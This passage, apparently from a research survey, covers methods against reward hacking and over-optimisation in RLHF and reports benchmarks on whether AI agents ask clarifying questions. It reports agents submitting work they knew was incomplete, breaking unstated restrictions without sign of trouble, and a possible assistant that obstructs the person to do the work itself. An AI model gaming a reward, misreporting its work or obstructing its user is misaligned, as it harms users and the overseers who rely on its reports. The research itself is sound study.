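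Ensembles also seem to do little for ordinary accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles with single reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs from outside the training data. In four settings, the ensemble changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points.

### A distribution in place of a score

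Hahami and colleagues replace the single score with a probability distribution over each answer's reward. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per answer, so they derive an *effective reward* from the distribution in two ways. Suppose the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

The Bayesian derivation imagines a yes-or-no event, "this answer is optimal", which has probability exp(r/t) if the reward is r. Because r is uncertain, the event's overall probability is the average, E[exp(r/t)]. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the original model's probability for the answer, which serves as the prior. The result has the same form as the best policy above if exp(effective reward / t) equals E[exp(r/t)]. For a Gaussian, that average is exp(μ/t + σ²/(2t²)), so

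effective reward = t × log E[exp(r/t)] = μ + σ²/(2t)

Uncertainty earns the answer a bonus.

In the robust derivation, the adversary described earlier pays t times the KL divergence for changing the distribution. Against a Gaussian, the adversary does best by lowering the mean by σ²/t and leaving the variance alone. The payment for this is σ²/(2t), so

effective reward = μ − σ²/t + σ²/(2t) = μ − σ²/(2t)

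Here uncertainty brings a penalty of the same size.

Suppose t is 0.5 and the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one familiar and one unusual. The familiar answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unusual answer has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Effective reward | Familiar answer | Unusual answer | Probability of the unusual answer after training |
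|---|---|---|---|
| mean only | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| with the bonus | 1.04 | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The bonus comes from assuming, in addition to Bayesian uncertainty, that exp(r/t) is the probability that an answer is optimal. Without this assumption, the KL term does not depend on the reward, so a system that maximised the expected value of the training objective could swap the order of averaging as before, and only μ would matter. The "prior" in this derivation is over answers, not reward functions, so the distribution over rewards has to come from elsewhere, such as an ensemble or a *Bayesian last layer*, which keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's final weights.

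The accuracy of the penalty depends on the estimate of σ², which is typically off by about 71% with five ensemble members. Reducing t from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the penalty, along with any error in it, ten times as large. Hahami and colleagues use the same t for the KL term and the adversary for simplicity, but a developer could set them separately. They also warn about calibration, because ordinary comparison data don't record how confident annotators are. An annotator who is 51% sure produces the same label as one who is 99% sure. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave it to others to test whether this particular penalty works best.

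### A sparse prior

The method of Duan and colleagues does place a prior on the reward. It calculates an answer's reward as

sum over factors of [how strongly the answer shows the factor] × [weight of the factor]

Both quantities are at least zero and have priors from the Gamma family of distributions over positive numbers. The priors encourage *sparsity*, meaning that few factors are active in any one answer and few have much weight overall. Training approximates the posterior over both quantities. The hope is that incidental features such as length or formatting lose their weight because the model can explain people's choices without them.

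With 40,000 comparisons and a small open model, Gemma 2B, the method raised accuracy on new comparisons from the same source from 68.8% to 74.2%, and on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%. Duan and colleagues also used a test in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 with the ordinary reward model to 0.12. However, a sparse prior has a drawback for safety, because it favours giving little weight to a feature that matters only in rare situations, which may look much like an incidental one.

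The evidence from reinforcement learning is less convincing. Duan and colleagues used the reward model to train two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks. But the average gains calculated from their individual benchmark scores are only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5 comes from two tests of trivia and reading comprehension, and the second model lost 11.8 points on a test of common sense. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training, and on average preferred the trained version in 51% of cases and the original in 31%. This suggests the training helped, but an ordinary reward model might have helped too.

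### Pessimism without a prior

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy implies that t × log(new probability / original probability) equals the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the language model acts as its own reward model. DPO can also over-optimise. In their experiments, the model's answers improved for the first few passes through the data and then became considerably worse.

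Their method, PEPO, has no prior over rewards. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one version of the language model on each, and gives each answer a probability based on the lowest that any version assigns it. Suppose two versions give three answers these probabilities, and ignore a correction that puts the versions on a common scale:

| Answer | First version | Second version | Lower of the two | Final probability |
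|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

To sample from the last column, the system draws an answer from one version and accepts it with probability [lower of the two versions' probabilities for that answer] / [probability under the version it was drawn from]. It accepts 55% of draws here, and fewer when the versions disagree more.

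Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose typical answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers poorly. The proof assumes finite lists of prompts and answers, and the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. In tests with Llama, a judge preferred PEPO's answers to the original model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Most of these tests used a faster approximation that combines the versions one word fragment at a time, and the proof does not apply to it. Using too many versions made performance worse for two of the models, because each version had less data. Training the versions on separate data makes their errors less alike, but they all start from the same language model and learn from the same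 kinds of annotators.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, study differences between annotators. Their model gives everyone the same reward function but lets beta depend on characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They estimate the reward and beta together, without a prior, and calculate *confidence intervals*, ranges that would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples if the model were correct.

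They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries. They then had a language model write many answers to each of 805 prompts and selected one, either by the highest estimated reward or by the highest lower end of the interval. A different reward model scored the selected answers:

| Candidates per prompt | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
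| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

When three other selection methods are included, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, always by a small margin. But it did not prevent over-optimisation. The values in both columns fall after 40 candidates, and the lower bound did worse with 128 candidates than with 20.

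One reason may be that the intervals cover only sampling error. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The answer with the significantly higher score uses tequila, which makes a different drink, although the other answer continues into unrelated messages. An interval cannot show that the reward model is rewarding the wrong thing. The model of annotators has a similar limit, because it makes someone who wants something different from the majority look less rational, much as a robot mistakes the torn person's reversals for errors.

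### From a cautious reward to an uncertain assistant

These methods apply uncertainty during training or when selecting an answer. Each answer still gets a single number, however large the penalty, and reinforcement learning optimises that number like any other reward. The finished model asks questions only if training rewarded them. Uncertainty about the reward model also differs from uncertainty about what a particular user wants. Every member of an ensemble may predict that annotators will like a confident reply to a vague request, even though the user's meaning is unclear. PEPO keeps some uncertainty after training, because its versions still vote on each answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that it could reply "I do not know" when the versions disagree too much to accept any answer.

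An assistance game gives the finished system a reason to act on its doubt about the user. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger one than earlier work had. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The plan of the house is theta, and only the person sees it. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each wrong placement or removal. The game draws its plans from a dataset of houses, which serves as the prior. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

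Assistants trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also common in RLHF, barely helped. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks improved the results slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

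The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the plan from acting on it. A neural network takes the history so far as input and estimates the probability of each block type at each location, giving an approximate posterior over theta. It also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of moves, and the network learns from the moves that the search ranks highest. The network tended to become overconfident about the houses it had seen most recently, so training also penalises it for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

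The human model came from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Simulated people who simply maximised reward built much faster than the real ones and predicted their actions poorly. A model that combined imitation with planning did much better. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to compare their assistant with two others that imitate the usual stages of language-model training. One learned to predict people's building actions, and the other also learned from an expert human assistant:

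| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 245 | – |
| prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Human participants in a study rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero learned from the correction and removed others like them.

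This is good evidence that a system can plan under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. It is weaker evidence about misspecification, because the test houses came from the same source as the training houses and the true reward always had the assumed form. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, partly because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. They outline how the approach could work for language models. A large collection of task descriptions would serve as the prior, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. An assistant rewarded at the end of a conversation has a reason to ask questions early. But the judge would still be a proxy, and the collection of tasks would have to include what real users want.

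### Whether current models ask

Language models often recognise that a request is unclear but don't ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although many also labelled clear questions ambiguous. When the same models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying background documents made them ask even less. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers more than admissions of doubt. The models they tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were old by 2026.

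Newer models that work as agents ask more often, but they vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 office tasks each, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two models that asked did not put their first question until, on average, 43% to 50% of the way through the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that Claude often recognised that it could not complete a task but submitted its work anyway, while GPT 5.4 mostly pursued the wrong goal with high confidence.

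An agent that does not ask for clarification has to guess, and its guess reflects an implicit prior about what users want. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined agents that search the web and write research reports, including one based on GPT-5.4. They removed details from the users' questions, such as the time period or the criteria for a comparison. The reports then met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as reliably as before. A user who checked the citations would therefore find little sign that the report had answered a different question. The agents' searches drew less on the user's question and more on what the models had learned in training, and the agents often went ahead without asking even when they had noticed that details were missing.

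Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear or missing, agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, they completed only 2.1 points fewer, but they complied with the intended restrictions 73 points less often. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents asked could have rescued unfinished work but would have left most violations in place. An agent without a goal can tell that it is stuck, but one that is unaware of a restriction can carry on without any sign of trouble, as in the lava problem. To ask in such cases, the agent would need a prior that gives some probability to rules nobody has mentioned.

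The same experiment paired each model with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. This rate therefore depends partly on product design, and a developer may be able to change it without retraining the model.

Evidence from actual use is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, cautions that Claude may stop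 at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the result. A model can also learn to ask on difficult tasks without estimating how likely each interpretation is.

Researchers have tried several ways to train models to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates conversations with users, scores each possible question by how accurate the final answer becomes, and trains the model with DPO to ask only when necessary. This comes close to teaching the value of information directly, but *Let Me Clarify* reports that such behaviour "remains scarce in practice".

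A system can also measure uncertainty while it is in use. *CLAIM* (2026) sends a request to several different language models, groups answers with similar meanings, and treats the request as unclear if the answers are spread over many groups. If someone asks for gift ideas and the models assume different recipients, the system has reason to ask who the gift is for. But if all the models make the same assumption, the measured uncertainty is zero, even when that assumption is wrong for the user.
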